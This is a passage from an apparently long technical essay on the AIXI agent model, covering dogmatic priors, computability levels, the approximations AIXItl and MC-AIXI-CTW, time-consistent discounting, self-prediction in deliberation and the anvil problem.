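A bad prior can make the agent fail even where a sensible agent would do well. Suppose R always pays 1 and m = 10, but the agent gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment in which the first pull of R ends all payments. Even if R paid 1 every time in every other environment, pulling it would be worth at most 0.01 · 10 = 0.1, while always pulling L is worth 6, so the agent pulls L. Each pull of L pays 0.6, as it would in that environment, so the weight of 0.99 never falls.

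Leike and Hutter turn this into a general construction, which they call the *dogmatic prior*. They scale rewards so that every value lies between 0 and 1, and take any computable policy π. Then they define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Their new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is a legitimate prior for AIXI, since it still gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

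While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), respectively. Deviating from π yields no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the expected value of π is greater than ε, following π is the only optimal action. With ε = 0.01, AIXI follows π unless it expects π to yield less than 1% of the maximum reward.

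The policy π can be poor. Leike gives two examples in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. When AIXI chooses among several levers, a dogmatic prior can keep it on any lever whose expected reward isn't zero. When AIXI predicts bits, it may get only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them. A horizon of one cycle prevents this second failure, because later punishment doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about the next reward.

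Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed last cycle. The universal machine scrambles the agent's first m actions with a string of m random bits before passing them to the environment program. The percepts then have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine looks contrived, since all its programs are longer than m bits and it has to be rebuilt if m increases.

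The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss on such grounds. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits if ε = 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary one takes a number of extra bits that depends mainly on the lengths of the descriptions of π and the ordinary machine. Switching machines therefore changes program lengths only by a constant, which limits the number of errors in pure prediction, where the predictor sees the outcome whatever it guesses. This offers little reassurance about AIXI, which may never see the outcome that would correct it.

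These results bear on Hutter's 2003 claim that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. He could prove that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly that policy's choice at some point and punishes every other choice. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the prior.

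Nobody has shown that a reasonable choice of machine leads to dogmatic behaviour, and Leike proposes treating the machines that do lead to it as examples of unnatural machines. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The lever calculation therefore shows that AIXI *can* explore without an extra rule, and how much it explores depends on its prior.

One remedy is to add an exploration rule. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the diagnosis and recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while and then draws again. The agent eventually draws even environments with small weights. Leike proves that the value of this agent's policy converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class.

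The guarantee has a drawback, because an agent that eventually tries everything also tries things it can't undo. Once it is in a trap where all actions are equally bad, any action counts as optimal, so the agent satisfies the guarantee. Leike credits Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. In an environment with real traps, AIXI's policy of not experimenting might be better.

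### Missing probability

ξ is a semimeasure, so its probabilities can sum to less than one. Suppose that three groups of programs fit the history and that, after the next action, the first group prints a reward of 1, the second prints a reward of 0 and the third goes on computing forever without printing anything. If their posterior weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to only 0.8.

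AIXI can't exclude the silent programs, because no general method can distinguish a program that will never print again from one that needs a long time. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.8 would make them sum to one, but then ξ could no longer be approximated from below. Leike and Hutter describe the use of unadjusted semimeasures as mainly a technical trick. One can read the missing 0.2 as the probability that the environment ends or the agent dies, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

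The gap affects the choice of formula because, with ξ, the recursive and one-line forms of expectimax define different agents. Leike and Hutter use an environment with two actions to show how much these agents can differ. The first action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment produces no further percepts. The second gives a small reward, say 0.01, followed by rewards of 0 forever.

| | First action | Second action |
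|---|---|---|
| Recursive value | 1 | 0.01 |
| Iterative (one-line) value | 0 | 0.01 |

The recursive agent prefers the first action. The one-line form omits the reward of 1 if m is greater than 1, because no complete sequence of percepts up to cycle m follows the first action. Leike and Hutter say that using the iterative value amounts to assuming that the agent survives forever.

An agent that follows the famous equation literally with a semimeasure therefore doesn't maximise expected reward, as AIXI is usually said to do, while the recursive version does. Hutter's 2005 book uses the iterative form to define an AIXI with an endless future. Leike and Hutter explain this form as the natural way to adapt minimax search to chance events. If the true environment has no missing probability, the difference between the two versions shrinks with experience, because ξ's predictions approach μ's along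 the agent's history.

### How far from computable

AIXI is incomputable, but there are degrees of incomputability, and some leave more room for approximation than others. Three levels matter here:

- A quantity is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy and then stop.
- It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below without ever knowing how close it is. ξ is at this level.
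- It is *limit-computable* if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. The guesses may go up and down, and the program never knows when they have settled.

Conditional probabilities under ξ are limit-computable. Each is a fraction whose numerator and denominator can both be approximated from below, so the estimate of the fraction can rise or fall as the two approximations improve. Beyond the third level, ordinary computers can't produce guesses that converge. That would require a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop.

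Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, since otherwise it can't guide practical work. Their results depend on which form of the value the agent uses and on whether the agent must be exactly optimal.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in a known computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | Not computable; at most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
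| AIXI, iterative value, fixed last cycle | Not computable; at most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, iterative value, endless future | Not limit-computable on some universal machines; at most two levels above | Not limit-computable on some universal machines; at most one level above |

Exact optimality is hard because of ties. If L and R have exactly the same value, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing forever, so the recommended action may never settle. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can keep its current choice until another action looks clearly better. Since the estimates converge, the agent eventually stops switching.

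Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their theorem covers only the iterative agent with an endless future, on a specially constructed universal machine. The lower bound proven for the exact recursive agent is weaker. On some machines, that agent is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. Since the halting problem is limit-computable, these results leave open whether the exact recursive agent is too. Every version of AIXI is still incomputable on every universal machine.

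The proof of that last statement is by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's policy. An environment could then run this program and give a reward of 0 until the agent first does something AIXI would not do, and a reward of 1 forever after. This environment would be computable, so ξ would give it some positive weight w. AIXI would receive 0 in every cycle and learn to predict this, so its expected reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) would eventually fall below w. But deviating would have an expected reward of at least w, because the environment with weight w would then give a reward of 1 forever. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

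The argument also shows that AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class, even though the mixture ξ belongs to it. The argument uses the computability of AIXI only to ensure that ξ gives the hostile environment a positive weight. Any positive weight would lead to the contradiction, so the hostile environment can't be in the class. A part of the world that calculated exactly what AIXI would do for every history could be used to build the hostile environment, so no environment in the class can contain such a part.

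This conclusion needs a qualification if the last cycle m is fixed. There are then only finitely many histories, so a long enough program could store AIXI's action for each of them in a table. With two actions and three percepts, a table for m = 20 needs an entry for each series of up to 19 percepts, or about 1.7 billion entries. Unless the table can be compressed, the program has a weight of around 2^(−1.7 billion), and 20 cycles are too few for AIXI to learn that it is the right one. Leike and Hutter rule out such tables by requiring one program that works for every m.

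Other constructions avoid the problem by enlarging the class with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

### The size of the tree

Even with a computable replacement for ξ, the full calculation would be impractical. With two actions and three percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of paths by six, so the tree has 6^m leaves, or about 3.7 × 10^15 for m = 20. To choose one action, a computer that evaluated a billion leaves per second would need about six weeks for m = 20 and about seven million years for m = 30.

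Hutter deliberately leaves computing time out of the definition. He separates the number of cycles an agent needs to learn something from the computing time it needs, and AIXI is designed to keep only the number of cycles low. In his example, a message encrypted with RSA is easy for AIXI to read if it has the public key, because a very short program can find the prime factors of the key and decrypt the message. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but its weight depends only on its length.

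Two early constructions tried to bring the definition within reach of real computers. They cut the cost in different places.

### AIXItl

Hutter's own proposal is AIXItl, where l limits the length of programs and t limits their computing time per cycle. Hutter rejects the obvious approach of applying these limits to the environment programs in ξ and keeping the tree, because the result would be guaranteed to outperform only agents that search the whole tree by brute force. In chess, such agents play very badly in any reasonable amount of time.

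AIXItl searches through programs for agents instead. In each cycle, a candidate program outputs an action and a number, which is its claim about how much reward it can expect under ξ if it stays in control. The claim must never exceed the true value. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate every string of a given length l_P and check whether it is a formal proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs for which there is a proof.
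2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all remaining programs on the history for at most t steps each. A program that runs out of time gets a claim of 0.
4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest claim.

Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. With l = 100, choosing one action could mean running about 10^30 programs. The initial proof search takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, which Hutter expects to be a much larger number.

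In every situation, AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The guarantee covers only claimed values. A program could act brilliantly without having a high provable lower bound on its value, and AIXItl would not select it. Each claim also assumes that the program stays in control, although AIXItl may switch to a different one in the next cycle. The new program then has to take over in the middle of a plan, which Hutter compares to continuing another player's game of chess.

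AIXItl is computable, so it belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. Its program is short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of its time and length limits, but it isn't normally one of its own candidates because it needs about 2^l times as much computing time as it allows each candidate.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that keeps AIXI's overall structure but replaces the two parts that require heavy computation. It replaces ξ with *context tree weighting* (CTW), a method from data compression, and the full search tree with Monte Carlo (MC) search.

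Context tree weighting encodes the history as bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. A model in this class is a small decision tree that specifies how many recent bits matter in which situation. At each of its leaves, the model counts how often a 0 or a 1 has followed and turns the counts into a probability. The agent averages over all such trees up to a maximum depth D. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper from the same group, gives the formula:

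P(percepts | actions) = Σ_M 2^(−Γ(M)) · P_M(percepts | actions),

where M is a tree model and Γ(M) is the length of its code in bits. The structure is that of ξ, with simpler models getting more weight and actions serving only as inputs. If D = 1, for example, there are two models, one that ignores the previous bit and one that keeps separate counts for each of its values. Each has a weight of ½.

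The number of models grows enormously with D, but the agent doesn't have to go through them one by one. At each node of a single tree, it averages the probability from the node's own counts with the product of the results from its two branches, weighting both equally. The value at the root is exactly the weighted sum over all models. The agent creates nodes only as it needs them, so their number grows in proportion to the number of cycles and to D, whereas a complete tree would have around 2^D nodes.

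MC-AIXI-CTW plans by simulating a limited number of possible futures, drawing the percepts from its learned model. It records the average reward after each action it has tried in these simulations, and concentrates on actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Once a simulation goes beyond the explored part of the tree, there are no averages to use, so a simple policy, such as random selection, chooses the remaining actions up to the horizon. This part of the simulation is called a *playout*.

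The stand-in policy can change the decision. Take the game with two levers, w = ½ and two cycles, and suppose the agent evaluates its first action only by random playouts. If it pulls R first, the random second pull is worth 0.8 on average if R paid 1 and 0.3 if R paid 0. This gives

V(R) = ½ · (1 + 0.8) + ½ · (0 + 0.3) = 1.05,

V(L) = 0.6 + ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.5 = 1.15.

The agent would pull L, even though with a well-chosen second action R is worth 1.3 and L only 1.2. With more simulations, the search collects averages for the second action too, starts to prefer the better one after each payment, and its estimates approach the correct values. In a long game with few simulations, much of the estimate still comes from actions the agent wouldn't choose.

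Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems, including tic-tac-toe, a biased version of rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The agent began without knowing the rules and learned from its percepts alone. It reached optimal or nearly optimal play in the small games. In the hardest test, a version of Pac-Man in which it could perceive only a little of its surroundings, it learned to play sensibly but not optimally.

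## Checking the definition for a self-model

An agent can have a self-model in several senses. It may represent the process that chooses its actions, or it may assign probabilities to the actions it will take later. In a looser sense, it may represent its body as one object among others, as a robot does when it keeps track of its arm. AIXI's definition contains none of these. It allows the third, because an environment program can include an arm that moves in response to certain actions, just as it can include a cup or a lever. But the form of the equation excludes the first two. Verifying this requires checking every place where an action occurs in the equation.

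### The actions in the equation

In cycle t, AIXI's action is

a_t = argmax_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_(q: q(a_1 … a_m) = e_1 … e_m) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

| Where actions occur | What they are |
|---|---|
| a_t, left of the equals sign | The result of the calculation |
| a_t, under argmax | A variable that takes the value of each possible action in turn |
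| a_(t+1) … a_m, under max | Variables of the same kind, at later points in the tree |
| a_1 … a_(t−1), inside q(…) | Constants from the history, which the program q reads from its input tape |
| a_t … a_m, inside q(…) | Hypothetical inputs to q, one set for each path through the tree |

The other symbols stand for percepts, rewards, the last cycle and the length of an environment program. The only probabilities come from the weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) on programs that produce percepts, so no term gives the probability that AIXI takes action a.

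A past percept therefore eliminates the programs that failed to output it, while a past action only serves as input to the programs. Suppose the agent has pulled lever L nine times. A predictor that applied the length weights to the sequence of actions would predict a tenth L, because a program for "always L" is very short. AIXI has the same nine actions in its history but does not use them to predict the tenth.

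In his 2003 notation, Hutter underlines each symbol that has a probability and leaves conditions plain. He never underlines an action, because actions appear only as conditions. He chose this treatment, and in the same paper he lists an alternative he hadn't been able to rule out, in which the agent's actions are also random variables and ξ comes from conditioning on them.

The environment programs also don't contain the process that chooses the actions, because the argmax that selects them is outside every q. A program may still predict the agent's actions, as the guessing host in the cup game does. If the host is right 99 per cent of the time, the hypothesis includes an excellent model of the agent's behaviour, but AIXI uses that model only to work out where the ball will be. At the next node of the tree, AIXI still evaluates both cups, including the one the host expects it not to choose.

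### The policy is a variable too

The search over whole policies does have a symbol for the agent's behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the optimal policy as the π that maximises

Σ r_t · π(a_1 … a_t ‖ e_1 … e_(t−1)) · ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t),

summed over all cycles and all histories. The factor with π is a probability of actions given percepts, so it looks like exactly the kind of term that the other form lacks.

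But AIXI's definition takes an argmax over π. In the lever game, the policy "R, then R after a 1, otherwise L" gives the first action R a probability of 1, and the policy "always L" gives it a probability of 0. AIXI calculates a value of 1.3 for the first policy and 1.2 for the second, and selects the first because its value is higher, without evaluating which probability is correct.

Hutter's own policy form shows the contrast with a belief more clearly:

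a_t = argmax_(a_t) max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q).

Here p is a program for an agent, q is a program for an environment, and V(p, q) is the total reward when they interact. The formula weights each q by its length but doesn't use the length of p. AIXI averages over environments because it doesn't know which one it is in. The formula takes a maximum over p, whereas a weighted sum over p would express uncertainty about which policy the agent has.

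AIXI searches only policies consistent with the history, but it learns nothing about its own policy from this restriction, which excludes no future behaviour. After nine pulls of L, the remaining policies include "nine times L, then always R" as well as "always L". Hutter points out that p could range over all policies with the same result, provided that one changes their past actions to match the history. Dropping the corresponding restriction on q, by contrast, would erase everything AIXI has learned.

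### An agent that will pull L whatever happens

The lever game with two cycles gives a simple test. Lever L pays 0.6, and R pays either 1 or 0 in both cycles. Suppose that a fault will make the agent pull L in the second cycle, whatever happens in the first. The two possible first actions are then worth

L: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2,

R: 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

The agent should start with L, because it won't be able to use what it learns from R. AIXI still calculates a value of 1.3 for R and pulls it, because the fault doesn't change the comparisons at the later nodes.

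An agent with probabilities for its own actions could do better. Let s be its probability that it will take the best second action, and 1 − s its probability that it will pull L regardless. Starting with R is then worth

½ · (1 + s · 1 + (1 − s) · 0.6) + ½ · 0.6 = 1.1 + 0.2s.

This exceeds 1.2 only if s is greater than ½. AIXI acts as if s = 1, and experience can't lower s because s isn't in the equation.

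There is an important exception. Suppose the agent operates the levers with buttons, and in the second cycle both buttons move lever L. An environment program can represent this easily: it ignores the second action and pays 0.6. If AIXI gives this program a weight of β and the normal game a weight of 1 − β, starting with R is worth

(1 − β) · 1.3 + β · 1.1 = 1.3 − 0.2β.

AIXI then prefers L when β is greater than ½. With β = 1 − s, this is the same threshold as before. AIXI can therefore make the right choice by believing that a button will stop working, without any belief about its own later choice.

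For AIXI to learn this from experience, its history has to record the action it selected, not the one the fault substituted. If the history records L, it contains no evidence of a broken button for a program to explain. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, discusses hardware that overheats and makes unintended decisions, and concludes that AIXI wouldn't learn to predict them because it "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them".

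### A prize that the agent never collects

A later action can also differ from the plan without any fault, because the agent's rule may rank actions differently by then. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which the agent loses all its reward this way.

The agent may claim a prize once. In cycle k the prize is worth k/(k+1), so its value starts at ½ and grows towards 1. The agent knows all this and has a moving horizon that covers the current cycle and the next.

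| Cycle | Cash in now | Wait, then cash in | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Wait |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Wait |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | Wait |
| 9 | 9/10 | 10/11 | Wait |

In cycle 1, the inner maximum for cycle 2 is the larger of 2/3 for cashing in and 0 for waiting, since cycle 3 is beyond the horizon. The best plan is "wait, then cash in". In cycle 2, the horizon extends to cycle 3, and the best plan is again "wait, then cash in". This repeats every cycle, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

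If the inner maxima were predictions of the agent's next action, every one of them would be wrong, even though the agent knows its environment perfectly. Each inner maximum uses the agent's current horizon, but the agent will use a different horizon when it acts in the next cycle. Experience would not correct the error, because the agent correctly calculates what it would receive *if* it cashed in during the next cycle, so no percept ever contradicts its calculation.

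With a fixed last cycle of 9, the agent keeps to its first plan, so it waits eight times and then earns 0.9.

Moving horizons are common in practice, for example in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious failures of this kind seem rare in games, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

Removing the last cycle doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. Each day of work gives a reward of 0 and each day of holiday gives a reward of 1. With a last cycle of m = 110, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. As m increases, the best plan starts with more days of work, so an agent that takes the action that is best for arbitrarily large m works for ever and also gets no reward, although its horizon never moves.

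### Discount weights that keep a plan stable

People sometimes change their plans in a similar way. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. Economists call such preferences *time-inconsistent*.

Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which agents avoid this. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent in cycle k gives to a reward in cycle t. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the policy that is best by its weights in one cycle is still best by its weights in later cycles. This is the case exactly when

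d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k,

where α_k may depend on k but not on t. The agent may scale all its weights up or down as it gets older, but the ratio between the weights of any two future cycles must stay the same.

For one half of the proof, multiplying all weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the best policy remains the best. For the other half, suppose the ratio between the weights of two future cycles changes. Then there are two rewards, one in each cycle, between which the agent is indifferent now but won't be later. Slightly increasing the reward it will later reject makes the agent prefer that reward now, but it will still prefer the other one later.

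*Hyperbolic discounting*, which economists often use to describe people, shows how this happens. In its simplest form, the weight is 1/(1 + t − k). Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.6 in cycle 2 or wait for a reward of 1 in cycle 3. In cycle 1, these are worth 0.6 · ½ = 0.3 and 1 · ⅓ ≈ 0.33, so the agent plans to wait. In cycle 2, they are worth 0.6 and 0.5, so it takes the smaller reward.

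| Scheme | Weight in cycle k of a reward in cycle t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed last cycle m | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Moving horizon of H cycles | 1 if t < k + H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), with κ > 0 | No |
| Geometric | γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Power | t^(−α), with α > 1 | Yes |

With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, the agent in the prize game compares discounted rewards of 0.9 · ½ = 0.45 for cycle 1, 0.81 · ⅔ = 0.54 for cycle 2, about 0.547 for cycle 3 and about 0.525 for cycle 4. It plans to cash in during cycle 3 and follows that plan. If the weights may depend only on the delay t − k, geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Lattimore and Hutter's condition allows many more schemes, because any weights are consistent if the agent attaches them to particular cycles and never revises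 them.

The condition also distinguishes the power weights in the table from a moving horizon proportional to the agent's age, two schemes that Hutter had treated as qualitatively alike in 2003. He found the moving horizon appealing because people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. In the prize game, an agent whose horizon covers 2k cycles waits forever, just like the agent that looks two cycles ahead. With power weights and α = 1.1, the agent cashes in immediately, as it planned, and gets ½.

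Small inconsistencies cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, that depends on how much the weights change from cycle to cycle. Rounding errors in a geometric scheme are therefore harmless, as is cutting off a consistent scheme at a fixed depth, if the depth is large enough. In the prize game, the moving horizon adds a full unit of weight to a new cycle every time, so the limit does not rule out a large loss.

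### Later selves as other players

An agent that knows its weights will change can take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent as a series of players, one for each cycle. Each player chooses a single action and evaluates the outcome by its own weights. The players follow a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a policy from which no player would gain by deviating alone at any history.

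The prize game with the two-cycle horizon has exactly two such policies, cashing in at any odd cycle or cashing in at any even cycle. Under the even-cycle policy, the player in cycle 1 waits because it expects the player in cycle 2 to cash in for 2/3. The player in cycle 2 expects the player in cycle 3 to wait, so waiting would earn it nothing within its horizon, and it cashes in. The agent earns 2/3, whereas an agent with the same horizon that uses ordinary expectimax earns 0. The only difference between them is that the first agent predicts its next action where expectimax takes a maximum.

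This solution requires the agent to know exactly how its weights will change, and the players to settle on the same equilibrium. If they had settled on the odd cycles, the agent would have got only ½. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights. They also prove that, for some changing weights, no ordinary expectimax agent with a single fixed set of weights would behave like the players. So an agent that predicts its own later choices can behave in ways that adjusting the discounting alone can't reproduce.

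### Does the inner maximum assume anything?

One way to read the maxima at later nodes is as an assumption that the agent will act optimally later. Lattimore and Hutter use this language when they attribute the endless waiting to an agent that "believes it is time-consistent, but may not be". Similarly, Wyeth prefers agents that optimise only their current action because such agents don't have to assume that they will control all their future actions.

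On the other reading, the later actions are variables in an optimisation, and the calculation involves no assumption about what the agent will do. The best policy in the lever game is worth 1.3 whether or not an agent follows it, just as a chess position can contain a mate in three that the player will never find.

The second reading seems right about the arithmetic. But AIXI also carries out the first action of the best policy it calculates, and this may be a mistake if it doesn't go on to follow the rest of that policy. The assumption therefore enters when the agent acts on the result, and is not a hypothesis in the equation.

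For AIXI as defined, with a fixed last cycle, the assumption is also true. Planning again in every cycle reproduces the old plan, and the tapes deliver every selected action to the environment. A prediction of the agent's later actions would only repeat the plan, so the agent loses nothing by not having one. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as the standpoint of a dualist with a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. If someone uses the same equation where the assumption is false, the agent can't correct it from evidence as it would a false hypothesis about the environment, because the assumption has no weight to reduce.

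### Deliberation and prediction

Philosophers have long debated whether an agent *should* be able to predict its own choice while making it. The slogan for the thesis that it can't is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, links this thesis to a broadly Kantian contrast between two points of view. An observer can treat an agent's action as an event to forecast, while the agent has to treat it as something to decide.

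He distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of the options a probability of zero or one. In the strong version, the person gives them no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong version in 1977, and Levi defended it against Rabinowicz's objections in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

Their main argument is about bets. If a person's probability for an event is p, they should be willing to pay up to p · S for a bet that pays S if the event happens. The highest price they would pay, divided by S, is their *betting rate*, which can be used to measure p. Spohn argues that this measurement fails when the bet is about the person's own choice.

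Suppose a single cycle remains in the lever game and R is still untried, so L is worth 0.6 and R is worth 0.5. Someone offers the agent bets that it will pull R:

- The first bet costs 0.90 and pays 1.10. If the agent accepts it and pulls R, it can expect 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is better than 0.6, so it accepts.
- The second bet costs 0.01 and pays 0.06. If the agent accepts it and pulls R, it can expect 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so it refuses and pulls L.

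Accepting the first bet would normally indicate a probability of at least 0.82 that the agent will pull R, while refusing the second would indicate at most 0.17. No probability fits both decisions. The agent considers only the net gain, because it can make sure it wins the bet.

Levi's version leads to a different problem. An agent that prefers a to b should be willing to pay any price up to S for a bet that pays S if it does a, since it can do a and collect. Its betting rate for a is then 1. If this rate is also its probability, the agent is certain that it will do a, so b is no longer a real possibility. A theory of rational choice would then apply only to agents with one option. To avoid this, Levi prefers to give up the assumption that the agent assigns probabilities to its own actions.

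Rabinowicz objects that the link between probabilities and bets needn't be as tight as the argument requires. He also objects that an agent may be willing to take the bet together with the action but not by itself. If it has any doubt that it will carry out the action, paying nearly S for a chance to win S is foolish. Levi answers that such an agent isn't treating the action as an option, which in his sense is something the agent is sure to carry out if it chooses to. AIXI's definition makes a similar assumption about its output tape, and the faulty lever-puller violates it.

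Other critics reject the thesis more broadly. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects arguments for it based on agency, betting and decision theory, as well as the worry that choice would become vacuous. He also suggests many theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own options. Vavova, in a commentary on Hájek, summarises his verdict as that the thesis has absurd consequences and only bad arguments in its favour. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) places James Joyce on the same side. Joyce allows deliberators to have probabilities for their own acts, but holds that someone who considers herself free needn't base them on the evidence an observer would use. That concession brings him fairly near to his opponents, and part of the dispute may be about what "probability" means.

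Rabinowicz argues that an agent could have probabilities of consequences given actions without having probabilities for the actions themselves, even though the textbook definition of P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). AIXI's double-bar probabilities ν(e ‖ a) are an example, and they are enough to determine the best action.

Levi's more moderate claim also holds for AIXI's current action. He says only that a probability for one's own choice is a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that it is incoherent. If someone told the agent in the two-cycle lever game that it had a 90 per cent chance of starting with L, R would still be worth 1.3 and L 1.2, because each value is calculated on the assumption that the agent takes that action.

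The argument doesn't extend to the inner maxima, though. The probability s of taking the best second action changed the value of the first action, and so changed the decision. According to Rabinowicz, most defenders of the thesis apply it only to the present choice, and Levi sees no obstacle to assigning probabilities to one's later choices. Rabinowicz adds that an agent facing a series of decisions may need such predictions. AIXI therefore leaves out more than the thesis would justify.

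Choosing a complete policy in every cycle evidently doesn't always settle an agent's later actions, though a defender of AIXI could reply that the present choice includes them all. An agent with a fixed last cycle does go on to do what it chose. But the agent in the prize game chooses in every cycle to cash in during the next one, and it never does. It would have earned more by predicting its later actions.

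## What AIXI can and cannot learn about its own body

Suppose someone connects a robot's camera and motors to a computer that runs an approximation of AIXI. The robot's arm is part of the environment, just as a lever is. The computer is physically part of it too, but AIXI's definition places the agent's computation outside the environment, connected to it only by the input and output tapes. No real machine could run AIXI exactly, because AIXI is incomputable. Any dispute about AIXI's body must therefore concern either approximations or an ideal AIXI that controls a robot from outside the world.

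Critics have argued for over a decade that a robot controlled by AIXI might wreck its own computer, and defenders have replied that it would learn not to. The two sides are often answering different questions. One is whether AIXI can predict the consequences of damage to its hardware, such as a black camera image, a dead arm or an end to rewards. The other is whether AIXI can represent that damage changes how it chooses, so that some other rule selects its actions from then on. AIXI's equation has no term for the process that chooses its actions. This is a reason to doubt that AIXI can represent such a change, but it doesn't show whether AIXI can predict the consequences of damage.

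### The anvil problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with a man playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to images. Wyeth adds that a video game won't alter its player's brain. AIXI is in the same position as the player. A real agent, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on, its models have to fit inside that world, and it consists of parts that can change or work against each other.

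Comparing AIXI to a person playing a video game shows that AIXI can't model the process that chooses its actions, because the game can't contain the player's brain. The comparison leaves open whether AIXI can learn the consequences of harm to its body, since a game can contain a character whose death ends the game, and players quickly learn to keep that character alive.

The anvil problem is the worry that an agent like AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer, because none of its hypotheses describes the computer as the thing that does its thinking. The agent might do this out of curiosity or to get the scrap metal, without wanting to die.

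Suppose ten cycles are left and normal work gives a reward of 0.6 per cycle, for a total of 6. If the agent could smash the computer and carry on as before, it would get 2 for the scrap in the first cycle and 0.6 in each of the other nine, for a total of 7.4. Let p be the weight of the programs in which all rewards stop when the anvil lands. The expected reward for smashing the computer is then 7.4(1 − p), so the agent leaves it alone if p is greater than about 0.19. The agent can make this choice without knowing that it is the computer, as long as it gives those programs enough weight.

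An AIXI researcher, commenting anonymously on a 2014 critique, pointed out that AIXI already has such hypotheses. A program that prints a black image and the lowest reward forever after the anvil falls is an ordinary environment program. That makes p positive, but not necessarily greater than 0.19. Critics reply that a program that reproduces the history and then switches to black has to describe the switch, so it is longer than one that continues as before. If describing the switch takes ten extra bits, and these two programs are the only candidates, p is about 0.001 and the agent takes the scrap.

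This reply works against programs that add the switch as a special rule. But if a robot has a long and varied history in which it has seen many things break, the shortest program that fits probably simulates physical objects, including a camera on a cable, rather than predicting more of the same. In such a simulation, an anvil that flattens the camera makes the image black without any extra rule.

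The computer is a harder case than the camera. An environment program has to specify where in the simulated world the percepts come from, and what to output when that place no longer exists. Programs could differ in that output and still fit the past equally well. Neither side has calculated how much weight the right programs would get, and the question seems open to me.

### Watching the body

According to Wyeth, Hutter thinks the anvil problem won't matter in practice because the agent can watch itself through its camera, just as someone writing on paper can read the words and see the hand holding the pen. AIXI assigns no probabilities to its actions, but it predicts their visible results, and this can give it a model of its hardware. Hutter's argument is about the consequences of actions, and he allows one possible exception for the hardware that produces and stores the actions, which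 is the part that matters for choice.

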